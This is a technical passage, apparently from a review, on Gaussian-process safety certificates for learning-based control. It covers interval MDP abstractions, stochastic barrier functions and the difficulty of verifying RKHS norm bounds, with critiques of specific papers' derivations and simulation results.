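With ξ = 0.95, the theorem certifies an error of 0.01 in the scalar example after at most 63 episodes. Each episode uses a new band with its own failure probability, so with δ = 0.01 per episode, the guaranteed probability of overall success is only 37 per cent. Dividing δ by 63 raises it to 99 per cent. For a grid of a million points, this increases β only from 6.1 to 6.7.

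The gain is harder to keep low, because for β = 7 the theorem's condition requires k to be at least 66 from the first episode. Feedback alone would need a gain of 300 to certify the same error against a drift of up to 3, and that gain would grow much faster as the target error shrinks. But a gain of 66 may still be too high for a real machine, for the reasons given above. In the simulation, the error bound fell faster than guaranteed over the first ten episodes and then followed the guaranteed rate. The actual error was again well below the bound.

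### A simulated quadrotor in strong wind

In *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees*, Colombo, Beckers and Giribet (2026) use the trade-off between gain and model error to choose how strongly a quadrotor should react to tracking errors. They define aggressiveness as how sensitive the thrust and torque commands are to a small tracking error, and look for the least aggressive gains that still achieve a required accuracy.

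In the simulation, a one-kilogram drone had to finish a 20-second flight within 0.1 metres of its reference position despite strong wind and oscillating forces.

| Controller | Final position error | Typical rate of change of thrust, first 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Low gains | 0.351 m | 7.9 N/s |
| Position gains 1.8 times as high | 0.190 m | 10.4 N/s |
| Low gains with GP | 0.028 m | 8.1 N/s |

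Without the GP, the error was still 0.134 metres even with gains 2.5 times as high. The lowest gains were enough with the GP, and the commands were hardly more abrupt than before. Updating the model during the flight reduced the error slightly further, to 0.025 metres.

The GP's task was easier in the test than it would be outdoors. One of its 20 inputs was the strength of the simulated disturbance, which a real drone would not know, and its 1,162 training points came from flights at the same two strengths used in the tests. Colombo and colleagues also chose the gains by picking the smallest values that worked in simulation, rather than deriving them from the certified bound. They leave flights on a real drone to future work.

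The theorem's proof also has two gaps. First, it assumes that the uncancelled disturbance is at most a constant times the GP's prediction error. A quadrotor has only four inputs, its total thrust and three torques, but the disturbance has six components, so the quadrotor must tilt before it can cancel a sideways gust. Some sideways force would therefore remain even if the prediction error were zero. Second, the proof treats a ball as a set that the tracking error cannot leave, although the level sets of the Lyapunov function are ellipsoids. The simulation supports the idea that a better model permits gentler control, but the stated guarantee needs a stronger argument.

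### Trajectories that converge inside a safe set

Another kind of guarantee concerns two trajectories of the same controlled system. The system is incrementally stable if trajectories from different starting states converge to each other under the same external input. If the inputs differ, incremental input-to-state stability limits the remaining distance in proportion to that difference. An engineer could use this to predict how a robot will respond to a command without knowing exactly where it started.

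Earlier GP designs achieved this only up to a constant offset, because they bounded the model errors of the two trajectories separately. Sangeerth, Ghosh and Jagtap (2026), in *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets*, remove the offset by using the fact that both trajectories face the same fixed error function. Let x and x′ be two states of the scalar system with the same external input, and let L_e be the Lipschitz constant of the model error g − μ. The distance between them then satisfies

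rate of change of |x − x′| ≤ −(k − L_e)|x − x′|.

If k is above L_e, the distance between the trajectories shrinks to zero. As they approach each other, their model errors become equal and cancel in the difference. Both trajectories may still settle up to βσ/k from the reference.

The constant L_e comes from the same confidence band. The slope of a GP also has a posterior standard deviation, and when the band holds, the slope of the model error is at most β times that standard deviation. This bound does not add to the failure probability.

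To keep both trajectories within the safe set, the controller works in stretched coordinates. If h(x) is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary, and x_c is a point inside, the new coordinate is

χ = (x − x_c) / h(x).

For the interval from −1 to 1, with h = 1 − x² and x_c = 0, the state x = 0.5 maps to χ = 0.67, 0.9 to 4.7 and 0.99 to 50. The boundary maps to infinity, so any trajectory with bounded χ stays inside the safe set. This stretching also magnifies the model error near the boundary, and the gains must be large enough to compensate. The safe set does not have to be convex, but the straight line from x_c to each of its points must lie inside it.

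Sangeerth and colleagues simulated an oscillator with a five-lobed safe set and a predator–prey model, each with two state variables, using 1,500 noisy samples and a stated probability of at least 0.998. Both systems stayed within their safe sets. For the oscillator, the certificate guarantees that the distance between trajectories, measured in the stretched coordinates, halves about every 2.5 seconds. Designing the controller took 19 seconds, compared with 21 minutes for an earlier neural-network controller, which violated its stability conditions at about a third of the test samples.

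The band did not fail on any of 200 newly generated data sets. This is encouraging, but 200 data sets are too few to confirm a failure rate as low as 0.2 per cent, since a true rate of 1.5 per cent would still produce no failures about one time in 20. Sangeerth and colleagues also estimated the norm bound B from the simulated dynamics, which an engineer with a real machine would not have.

The method also needs at least as many independent inputs as state variables, which excludes even a simple pendulum, because a motor cannot set its angle and velocity independently. In the simulations, the training data came from the safe set before the certified controller existed, so on a real system another controller would have to keep the system safe while collecting those samples.

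## How is a learned model turned into a finite model that can be checked exhaustively?

A bound on the tracking error limits how far a robot strays from its path, but many tasks also prescribe an order of events, such as "reach the charging station without entering the stairwell first". Engineers write such requirements in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators like "eventually", "always" and "until". If a model has finitely many states, a computer can calculate the probability of meeting the requirement from each state, a process called model checking. A robot has infinitely many states, so the engineer groups them into cells and calculates the probability of moving from each cell to every other.

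The probability of moving from one cell to another is given as a range, because states in the same cell lead to different places and the confidence band leaves the dynamics uncertain. An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) therefore has finite sets of states and actions, with a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each transition. At each step, an imaginary adversary picks the probabilities that harm the controller most, provided they lie within the intervals and add up to 1. A guarantee that holds against this adversary holds for every system whose transition probabilities lie within the intervals.

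### From a cell to a probability interval

Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, introduced what they believed to be the first method of this kind for unknown dynamics. In *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression* (2022), they extended it from staying in a safe set to temporal logic. The construction has four steps:

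1. Divide the region of interest into cells, so that each cell lies entirely inside or entirely outside every goal and obstacle. Add one state for everything beyond the region, and treat it as a state the system can never leave.
2. For each cell and action, find a box that contains the GP's mean prediction for every state in the cell. This box is the mean image.
3. Find the largest σ in the cell and widen the box by βσ on each side.
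4. Compare the widened box with every possible target cell.

Both papers assume deterministic dynamics, with noise only in the measurements. So if the band holds, the fourth step assigns the transition probability 1 when the widened box lies inside the target and 0 when it misses the target. If the two partly overlap, the step gives the interval [0, 1], which is uninformative.

Process noise makes the intervals less extreme. Jiang, Zhao and Coogan (2022), in *Safe Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Planning via Interval MDP Abstraction*, integrate the noise density over the target cell. Take one state variable, a mean image of [0.4, 0.5], a model error of at most 0.05, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 and a target cell of [0.3, 0.6]. Before the noise acts, the next state lies between 0.35 and 0.55. The system is most likely to land in the target from the target's centre, 0.45, where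 the noise only has to stay within 1.5 standard deviations:

Φ(1.5) − Φ(−1.5) = 0.866,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. It is least likely to do so from either end of the range. From 0.35, the noise must lie between −0.05 and 0.25:

Φ(2.5) − Φ(−0.5) = 0.685.

The interval is therefore [0.685, 0.866]. With several state variables and independent noise, the limits for the separate variables multiply.

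Jackson, Frew and colleagues (2021), in *Strategy Synthesis for Partially-known Switched Stochastic Systems*, use a simpler calculation. They choose a cut-off for the noise, shrink the target by the model error plus the cut-off, and check whether it still contains the mean image. In the example, the cut-off can be at most 0.05, and the noise stays below that with probability 0.383. The interval is therefore [0.383, 1], much wider than the one from integration.

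### Value iteration

The computer next combines single transitions into a probability for the whole task. Suppose the task is to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and let pₖ(q) be the guaranteed probability of doing so within k steps from cell q. Goal cells have the value 1 and obstacles 0. All other cells start at 0, and each round of value iteration updates them:

pₖ(q) = maxₐ min_θ Σ θ(q′) pₖ₋₁(q′).

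For the lower bound, the controller picks the action a, and the adversary picks the probabilities θ. A similar calculation, with θ picked to help the controller, gives an upper bound. To verify a system whose actions someone else will choose, Jackson and colleagues also take the minimum over actions, so that the lower bound holds for any choice.

Suppose the example has a single action and the target is the goal. Everything above 0.6 is an obstacle, and everything below 0.3 is an ordinary cell with a lower bound of 0.5 from the previous round. The same integration gives a probability interval of [0.006, 0.309] for both the obstacle and the ordinary cell. The adversary gives every outcome its minimum probability, then assigns the rest starting with the worst outcome. The obstacle gets 0.309, the ordinary cell 0.006 and the goal 0.685. The new lower bound is 0.685 + 0.006 × 0.5 = 0.688.

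A helpful adversary could instead assign probability 0.866 to the goal and only 0.006 to the obstacle. No real state produces this combination, because when the goal has probability 0.866, the obstacle has probability 0.067. Separate intervals don't capture this dependence between the two probabilities, so the final bounds are wider. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) therefore looks for tighter abstractions.

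Once the values stop changing, the computer labels each cell. With a required probability of 0.95, a cell is satisfying if its lower bound is at least 0.95, violating if its upper bound is below 0.95, and undecided otherwise. A violating cell may still have a good chance of success, but that chance is below 0.95.

Some tasks require memory. For example, if a robot must visit two places in any order, its best move depends on which it has already visited. Jackson, Frew and colleagues turn such a requirement into a small automaton that records this progress, then run value iteration over pairs of a cell and an automaton state.

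### Where the failure probability belongs

The interval [0.685, 0.866] is valid only if the true dynamics lie in the band. In all three papers, Jackson and colleagues widen each interval to allow for the possibility that the dynamics lie outside it. With one state variable, they multiply both limits by 1 − δ and then add δ to the upper limit. For δ = 0.01, this gives [0.678, 0.868]. Jiang and colleagues instead assume that the band holds when they build every interval, so δ applies once to the finished model.

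When the unknown function is fixed, so is the true transition probability, and δ should count once. If the band contains the true function, the true probability lies in the original interval. Otherwise it can be anything, including zero, and widening the interval by 0.01 is not enough. The clearest examples are the deterministic systems of 2020 and 2022, where the probability of moving from a given state to the target is either 1 or 0, so an interval of [0.99, 1] is completely wrong if the true value is 0.

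Counting δ in every interval is also too cautious for long tasks. Suppose every transition is certain to be safe whenever the band holds. If δ = 0.01 is counted once, the engineer can be 99 per cent confident that the system stays safe forever. If it is counted in every interval, the adversary can send 1 per cent of the probability to the unsafe state at every step, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe falls to 37 per cent after 100 steps and approaches zero as the task continues.

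Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, separate the confidence over the data from the probability over the process noise. With a stated confidence over the data, their policy meets the requirement with at least a stated probability over the noise. Their adversary may choose new transition probabilities each time the system returns to a cell. As with the ellipsoids, this can only make the result more conservative.

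Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) take a third approach in *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis*. They assume the dynamics are drawn from the GP prior and add the posterior variance to the noise variance at every step. If σ is 0.025 throughout the cell, the interval in the example becomes [0.808, 0.854], much narrower than before. But this treats a fixed error as independent noise at each step, the same assumption that made the predicted spread more than six times too small in the earlier example with a constant offset. The paper's correctness theorem therefore does not hold for a fixed function, even when the prior is right.

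### Case studies

The 2023 paper by Reed and colleagues uses a deep kernel, in which a neural network transforms the inputs before an ordinary kernel compares them. The network can learn from a large data set, while the GP uses only a small part of it for predictions. Arrows in the table show the change after two rounds of refinement, in which the computer splits selected cells.

| Study and model | State variables | Data | Cells | Undecided share | Computing time |
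|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues (2022), GP | 2 | 2,000 | 16,384 | shown only as a map | 91 hours |
| Reed and colleagues (2023), deep kernel | 2 | 1,000 per action | 861 at first | 27% → 0.07% | 13 minutes |
| Reed and colleagues (2023), GP | 3 | 400 per action | 20,482 → 40,482 | 41% → 20% | 82 hours |
| Reed and colleagues (2023), deep kernel | 3 | 10,000 per action | 20,482 → 38,885 | 43% → 13% | 7.5 hours |
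| Reed and colleagues (2023), deep kernel | 5 | 50,000 per action | 21,171 → 42,633 | 67% → 39% | 5.7 hours |

All of these systems were simulated. The three- and five-variable systems modeled a car, and the three-variable task was to overtake a stationary car.

Most of the computing time goes into bounding the GP's mean and σ over each cell. In a smaller test from 2022 with 1,601 states, this step took 482 seconds, calculating the transition intervals took 20 seconds, and model checking took 0.2 seconds. More data reduced the undecided area, but only towards its size with known dynamics, where the grid still left some cells undecided. A common cause of undecided cells is a cell from which the system might return to the same cell. The adversary can then keep the system there forever, even if every real trajectory leaves after a few steps. Smaller cells often remove this possibility.

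The certified regions in the three studies by Jackson and colleagues need recalculating because their formula for β is wrong. The studies cite Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem but multiply the whole expression, including the norm bound B, by roughly the noise scale R. With R = 0.01, as in their experiments, this makes β about 100 times too small. Far from the data, the error bound is then only about 0.01B, although the true error can be close to B. The 2022 paper also derives B from the largest value of the dynamics, which ignores how steep they are.

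The 2021 paper has another error in its upper limits. With two state variables, it uses the probability that both noise components exceed the cut-off instead of the probability that at least one does, and it makes the same mistake with the model errors. If each of the four bounds holds with probability 0.99, the paper's upper limit on the probability of hitting an obstacle outside the widened image is 0.0002, but it should be 0.039. The formula in the 2022 paper does not have this error.

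Reed and colleagues tested their strategies by simulating 1,000 runs from each of several starting regions. Every run succeeded from the regions with a lower bound above 0.95, and from one with a lower bound of only 0.38. These results are consistent with the stated bounds but cover few starting points. The deep kernel can be overconfident. For one of the four actions in the two-variable system, only 21 per cent of the predictions were within two standard deviations of the true dynamics. Adding a layer to the network or changing its training raised this to over 95 per cent.

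### Splitting cells and collecting data safely

Much of the computation on a uniform grid goes to cells whose label is already clear. Reed and colleagues therefore score each cell by multiplying the gap between its two satisfaction bounds by the total width of its outgoing transition intervals. They split the highest-scoring cells in half along one dimension and repeat the calculation. After two rounds, the models with three and five variables had about a tenth as many cells as a uniform grid at the finest resolution.

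Splitting cells does not reduce the GP's own uncertainty, so Jiang and colleagues reduce it by collecting more data while the robot runs, without risking a violation. Their algorithm removes every action whose upper limit on the probability of reaching a failed cell is above zero. It then counts any cell with no actions left as failed and repeats the step. Among the remaining cells, it looks for groups in which the robot can circulate indefinitely. It prefers the group whose cells have the highest total covariance with the goal cell, because measurements there should reduce the uncertainty at the goal the most. The robot takes 250 measurements, the algorithm recalculates the intervals, and the process repeats until a plan meets the required probability.

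In the simulation, a robot had to cross sloping terrain, modelled as a 5 × 5 grid, and reach a goal while avoiding hazard cells. At first, only the two left-hand columns were safe and reachable. After 15 rounds on average, which took 74 seconds of computing, the algorithm found a plan with a guaranteed success probability of 1. The guarantee could reach 1 because the noise never exceeded 0.2, a fifth of a cell's width. However, Jiang and colleagues fixed β at 2, estimated the largest σ in each cell from 100 sample points, and drew the unknown terrain effect from a GP with the same kernel as their model. The simulation therefore tested the sampling strategy under favourable conditions, but did not test the probability that the band holds.

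### Tighter error bounds for deep kernels

A wide band leaves many cells undecided, so a tighter error bound can be as useful as a finer grid. In 2025, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, derived one for noise that never exceeds a known limit w̄. With v(x) again denoting the weights that the regression gives to the measurements, the bound at a state x is

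|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x)√(B² − c) + w̄|v(x)|√(2 ln(2/δ)).

Solving a quadratic optimisation problem gives c, a lower bound on how much of B² the measurements account for. Replacing the second term with w̄ times the sum of the weights' absolute values gives a deterministic bound, which holds for every possible noise sequence.

The following table shows the average bounds at δ = 0.05 for a simulated car with five variables, summed over the variables. The noise in each variable was at most 0.2.

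| Bound | Squared exponential kernel | Deep kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues | 3,475 | 581 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | 22.6 | 6.8 |
| Abbasi-Yadkori | 14.0 | 4.3 |
| New deterministic bound | 10.3 | 1.5 |
| New probabilistic bound | 5.6 | 0.46 |
| Actual error of the new model | 0.51 | 0.06 |

The deep kernel's probabilistic bound is about 0.09 per variable, less than half the noise limit. The 2025 paper also uses Chowdhury and Gopalan's β without the faulty factor. With that β, Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound for a linear system with two variables extends an average of 3.8 on either side of the mean for each variable. The state space in the 2021 study by Jackson and colleagues was only 4 units across, so a correct band that wide would have left almost everything undecided.

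The proof of the probabilistic bound covers only one state at a time. The paper's corollary replaces the bound with its largest value over a region, but this does not make it hold at all states simultaneously. A union bound over a grid, as in the band by Teutsch and colleagues, would fix this, but with a million grid points and two state variables it would raise the factor √(2 ln(2/δ)) from 2.7 to 6.0. The proof also requires weights that do not depend on the noise, but they do depend on it if the network and the GP use the same measurements, as the paper suggests. Using separate data sets would solve this problem. Neither issue affects the deterministic bound, although that still needs a valid B for the deep kernel.

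### Stochastic barrier functions

For a pure safety requirement, an engineer can avoid the transition intervals altogether. A stochastic barrier function V assigns every state a number that is never negative. It is at most η at the starting states and at least 1 at every unsafe state, and from any safe state its expected value rises by at most c per step. The probability of staying safe for N steps is then at least

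1 − (η + cN).

This is true because the sum of V and c times the number of remaining steps never rises on average, like the gambler's fortune in the derivation of the confidence band. The sum starts at no more than η + cN, so the probability that it ever reaches 1 is also at most η + cN. Unlike the control barrier functions in safety filters, V may rise in individual steps, so this method also works with unbounded noise.

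The GP enters through the condition on c. Reed and colleagues divide the safe set into cells and require the condition for every next state that the error bound allows. For a simulated pendulum under an existing controller, they found these values:

| Error bound | c | Guaranteed safety over 10 steps | Time to find V |
|---|---|---|---|
| New probabilistic bound | 0.000001 | over 99.9% | 136 s |
| New deterministic bound | 0.077 | 23% | 147 s |
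| Earlier deterministic bound by Hashimoto and colleagues | 0.499 | 0% | 2,979 s |

Because cN grows with the number of steps, small differences in c matter a great deal. The paper gives the first result 95 per cent confidence, separate from the safety probability, which is the right way to count δ. But this confidence depends on the bound that covers only one state at a time. The deterministic result avoids this problem but guarantees little after ten steps. On a linear system with four variables, both deterministic bounds guarantee nothing over ten steps.

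### The number of cells

As with the Lyapunov checks on a grid, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The 2022 study used 16,384 cells, 128 along each of two axes. At the same resolution, three variables need about 2.1 million cells and five need about 34 billion. The number of possible transitions grows with the square of the number of cells. Even if each cell still took about 20 seconds, as in the 2022 study, a three-variable model would take more than a year to build. The first five-variable model by Reed and colleagues had only about seven cells per axis, which helps explain why two thirds of its volume remained undecided.

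A better kernel narrows the intervals but does not change this growth in the number of cells. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses factored models, which describe groups of variables separately. If a system with six variables splits into two independent groups of three, a grid with 20 cells per axis needs 16,000 cells instead of 64 million. The reduction is smaller when the groups influence each other.

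Other recent work does not use a GP. Nazeri and colleagues use only recorded transitions and a Lipschitz constant, and do not assume a particular noise distribution. They calculate the regions that the system could reach from each cell, then bound the transition probabilities with the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions. This avoids the norm bound B, but the engineer must know the Lipschitz constant, and a cautious value widens the reachable regions. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a similar construction for nonlinear systems. *DARSY* (2026) is a software tool for building such models from data and computing policies on them. Its developers knew of no earlier general-purpose tool for this, since existing ones required an exact model.

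## Can the kernel and norm assumptions be checked?

Every frequentist certificate assumes that the unknown part of the machine's dynamics, g, lies in the RKHS of the chosen kernel, that its norm there is at most B, and that the noise is sub-Gaussian with scale R. If any of these assumptions is false, δ no longer bounds the probability that the true dynamics leave the band. An engineer can collect reasonable evidence about the noise, but the other two assumptions are harder to check because they concern g at every input, including those where nobody has measured it.

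### Testing the noise

Repeating a measurement at one input shows how much the noise scatters. The estimate of R doesn't have to be exact, because the determinant form of β stays valid with any upper limit on R, though the band gets wider. Teutsch and colleagues point out that the same is true of the noise parameters in their bounds. Their noise classes are nested, since bounded noise is sub-Gaussian, sub-Gaussian noise is sub-exponential, and sub-exponential noise has a finite variance. An engineer who doubts one class can therefore move to the next, broader class and accept a wider band.

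Some properties of the noise do not show up in repeated measurements. If 1,000 repeats all stay within a limit, the noise could still exceed it up to 0.3 per cent of the time (at 95 per cent confidence). For a controller running 60 times a second, that is up to about once every six seconds. A firm limit therefore has to come from the physics of the sensor or the disturbance. A constant sensor bias is the same in every repeat, so only a second instrument would reveal it. Noise can also be correlated over time. Teutsch and colleagues extend their sub-Gaussian bound to this case, if the engineer can supply an upper limit on the correlations.

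### Data limit the norm only from below

If the measurements have no noise, the smallest norm of any function in the RKHS that passes through the data is √(yᵀK⁻¹y). Since g also passes through the data, its norm is at least this large.

The data give no upper limit on the norm, because adding a large function that is zero at every measured input would leave them unchanged. Denser data only mean that such a function needs a larger norm to reach the same height between inputs. With a squared exponential kernel and a = 1, a function that is zero at two inputs one length-scale apart and reaches 1 halfway between them has a norm of at least 5.7. If the inputs are half a length-scale apart, the minimum is 22.6. In general, the minimum norm for a function that is zero at the measured inputs and 1 at some other point is 1/σ, where σ is the noise-free posterior standard deviation at that point.

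Noise can make even the lower limit on the norm wrong. Suppose g is zero everywhere and two measurements a tenth of a length-scale apart have errors of +0.1 and −0.1. The smallest-norm function through both points has a norm of 2, although the true norm is 0. If the noise never exceeds a known size, the correct lower limit is the smallest norm of any function that passes within that distance of every measurement.

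This gives a one-sided test. If the lower limit exceeds B, at least one of the assumptions is wrong, and the controller should stop relying on the band. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because ten far-apart measurements that are all zero could come from a function with a norm of 0 or one with a norm of 1,000.

A common workaround is to multiply the norm of the interpolating function by a safety factor. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) mentions this option and states that finding a reliable upper bound that isn't too conservative is an open problem. The method fails in the example with ten zeros because the interpolating function's norm is zero, and multiplying it by a safety factor leaves it at zero.

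### Why prior knowledge does not supply B

Engineers usually know something about a machine before they measure it, such as its largest torque or how quickly a contact force can build up. To use this knowledge, they would have to convert it into a norm. For a kernel that depends only on the difference between two inputs, the norm on the real line is

‖f‖² = (1/2π) ∫ |F(ω)|² / K(ω) dω,

where F and K are the Fourier transforms of the function and the kernel. The norm therefore gives most weight to frequencies that are rare in the kernel. For the squared exponential kernel, K(ω) shrinks like exp(−ℓ²ω²/2), so the weight on high frequencies grows extremely fast.

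A ripple 0.001 high that fades out over about ten length-scales has a norm of about 32 if its wavelength is one length-scale, and about 4 × 10¹⁴ if its wavelength is half that. With measurement noise of 0.1, this ripple would be practically undetectable, yet it would determine the norm of the whole function.

In their 2024 paper on safe optimisation, Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the RKHS norm. Some are limits of quantities computed from finitely many exact function values, and in practice these give only lower bounds. Others, like the Fourier formula, give good intuition about what the norm penalises. They knew of no realistic case in which anyone had used such a formula to turn prior knowledge into a numerical upper bound. They suggest that the problem has received little attention partly because many other kernel methods do not need such a bound. For example, to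 prove how fast a support vector machine learns, it is enough that the target lies in a suitable function space.

Control methods need a norm bound, and recent ones still assume it is known. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) assumes a known bound for every component of the dynamics. Jagdt and colleagues also assume a bound and refer to separate work on estimating it.

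### How the norm depends on the kernel

The norm is a property of the function and the kernel together, so a small change of kernel can change it a great deal. Consider a single bump, exp(−z²/2s²), where s now stands for its width. Inserting it into the Fourier formula with a squared exponential kernel of length-scale ℓ gives

‖f‖² = s² / (ℓ√(2s² − ℓ²)).

| Width of the bump | Squared norm |
|---|---|
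| 10ℓ | 7.1 |
| 2ℓ | 1.5 |
| ℓ | 1 |
| 0.8ℓ | 1.2 |
| 0.71ℓ | 5.6 |
| ℓ/√2 (about 0.707ℓ) or less | infinite |

A bump narrower than 0.707ℓ is not in the RKHS. Restricting the domain to an interval does not change this, because functions in this space are so smooth that their values on any interval determine them everywhere.

Under this formula, the norm is more sensitive to a length-scale that is too long than to one that is too short. If the engineer's length-scale is ten times too short for a bump, the norm rises only from 1 to 2.7, but if it is 42 per cent too long, the norm becomes infinite. It is easy to choose a length-scale that is too long. With few data, both short and long length-scales can explain the measurements, so maximising the marginal likelihood may return a value that is much too long.

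A wrong length-scale does less harm with Matérn kernels, because changing it leaves the set of functions in the RKHS the same and changes only their norms. With one input and ν = 3/2, a length-scale four times too long can multiply the norm by up to 8. The smoothness parameter ν has a larger effect. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) calculated some exact norms that show this, for functions on the interval from −1 to 1.

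| Function | ν = 1/2 | ν = 3/2 | ν = 5/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| sin(2πx) | 4.5 | 21.2 | 64.7 |
| Absolute value of x | 1.5 | infinite | infinite |

The last function has a kink at zero, as a friction force can have when a joint changes direction. Only the roughest of the three kernels can represent it exactly. A bound of B = 10 would hold for all three functions with ν = 1/2 but not for two of them with ν = 3/2.

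### Is membership in the RKHS a mild assumption?

Fiedler and colleagues describe RKHS membership as rather mild in many cases when treated as a qualitative assumption. Many common kernels are universal, meaning that functions in their RKHS can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain as closely as one likes. However, a function that can be approximated this way need not belong to the RKHS, and they call exact membership a much more stringent requirement.

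A bump of width 0.70ℓ illustrates both points. Its norm is infinite, but it differs by only about 0.01 from a bump of width 0.71ℓ, whose norm is 2.4. One can repair the proof of the band to allow for such a difference. If some function in the RKHS has norm at most B and is within ε of g everywhere, the band remains valid after adding

ε(1 + √N σ(z)/s)

to its half-width, where N is the number of measurements and s is again the noise setting in the regression. The first ε covers the difference at z itself, and the rest covers its effect on the measurements. With ε = 0.01, N = 1,000, s = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, this adds 0.04. The invisible ripple is harmless for the same reason, since leaving it out changes the function by only 0.001.

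The repair works only if the nearby function has a moderate norm. For a bump of width 0.3ℓ, cutting off the high frequencies gives an approximation with an error of 0.01 but a norm of about 370,000. Membership is therefore a mild assumption unless the length-scale is much too long. The engineer still needs a value for B, which now bounds the norm of the nearby function instead of g.

In an experiment, Fiedler and colleagues generated functions with a Matérn kernel (ν = 3/2) and ran the regression with a squared exponential kernel of the same length-scale. The mismatch made essentially no difference to the results of their optimisation algorithms. They suspect the correct length-scale mattered more than the wrong kernel.

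### What happens when the band is too narrow

Fiedler and colleagues also tested the usual practice of setting β to 2 instead of its theoretical value. They generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with an RKHS norm of exactly 10 under a squared exponential kernel. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a GP with the correct kernel, and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the mean everywhere.

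On average, the band failed in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is about 4,450, which would occur if the band always failed for some functions and never failed for the rest. For many of the functions, the band must therefore have failed almost always or almost never. The test's design helps explain this. According to the paper, all the measurements were between 0 and 1, so the band was 0 ± 2 on most of the interval. A function that rises above 2 there leaves the band regardless of the noise.

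A failed band does not always lead to an unsafe action, because the controller may never go where the band is wrong. The effect on safety was measured by running the tuning algorithm SafeOpt on 100 functions of norm 10, with 10,000 runs of 20 trials for each function. The first row of the table uses β = 2, and the next three use the theoretical β with different norm bounds and δ = 0.01. Performance is how far the final setting's score is above the safety threshold, as a share of the gap between the threshold and the best possible score.

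| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.9% |

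The paper's text reports that, for a single function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs were unsafe with β = 2, compared with 1,338 with B = 2.5 and none with the correct norm. Its table shows that the first two figures come from the worst of the 100 functions. The averages are much lower, and with B = 2.5 the average of 0.86 per cent would satisfy δ = 0.01. But a frequentist guarantee has to hold for each function separately, and with the same B, an engineer whose machine matched the worst function would see an unsafe trial in more than one run in eight.

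A wrong kernel had a similar effect. In another test, which used Matérn kernels, the regression's length-scale was four times too long. The paper reports that 12.57 per cent of all runs were unsafe, but also that the worst function had 943 unsafe runs in 10,000, or 9.43 per cent. They can't both be right, because an average can't exceed the worst case (the two figures may have been swapped). Either way, roughly one run in ten was unsafe, despite a stated limit of one in a hundred.

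### Why a very large B is not a solution

If an engineer who doesn't know B chose an enormous value, the certificate would probably be valid, but the system would hardly be able to explore. Even with the correct norm, 30 per cent of the SafeOpt runs never got started, and doubling B raised this to 68 per cent. It is also unclear what counts as enormous, since the norms in the examples above range from 1 to 4 × 10¹⁴.

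β contains B directly, so with a larger B the system needs more measurements to narrow the band to a given width. In the earlier one-dimensional loop, the state x = 1 passes the Lyapunov test only if the possible error there is below 0.46. Suppose the system measures repeatedly at x = 1, with s = R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. It needs 10 measurements if B = 10, 28 if B = 20 and 516 if B = 100. The number grows roughly with the square of B, and these measurements certify only one state. If each trial takes time and wears the machine, the system will run out of trials before it has enough measurements.

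### Estimating the norm from random functions

One can estimate the norm bound B from the data, rather than choose it in advance, by making an extra assumption. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates many random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise. Each function is a sum of kernel functions, partly fixed by the data and otherwise random, so its norm is easy to calculate. The method then sets B to at least the average of these norms plus a statistical margin.

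With few measurements, the random functions vary widely and B is conservative. As data accumulate, B approaches the true norm. For an example function with norm 1, the method required B to be at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

The guarantee assumes that the expected norm of the random functions is at least as large as the norm of the true function. Nobody can check this without knowing the true norm, and the paper acknowledges that one can construct functions that violate it. The assumption is most likely to fail when the true function has a very large norm and there are few measurements, which is also the most dangerous case.

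In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) replace the average with a high quantile. They generate 1,000 random functions, discard the nearly 80 with the largest norms, and use the largest remaining norm as B. With 99 per cent confidence, B exceeds the true norm with a probability of at least 90 per cent. Together with the band's own δ of 0.01, this guarantees safety with a probability of 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent.

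This result assumes that the true norm and the random norms are independent draws from the same distribution. The paper acknowledges that this amounts to placing a prior on the unknown function, which essentially makes the setting Bayesian. The 89 per cent therefore applies to a population of functions, even though the band itself is frequentist. In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the method underestimated the norm for two of them. These functions were also random sums of kernel functions, so the test shows that the method works when its assumption is roughly true, but not that a robot's dynamics satisfy that assumption.

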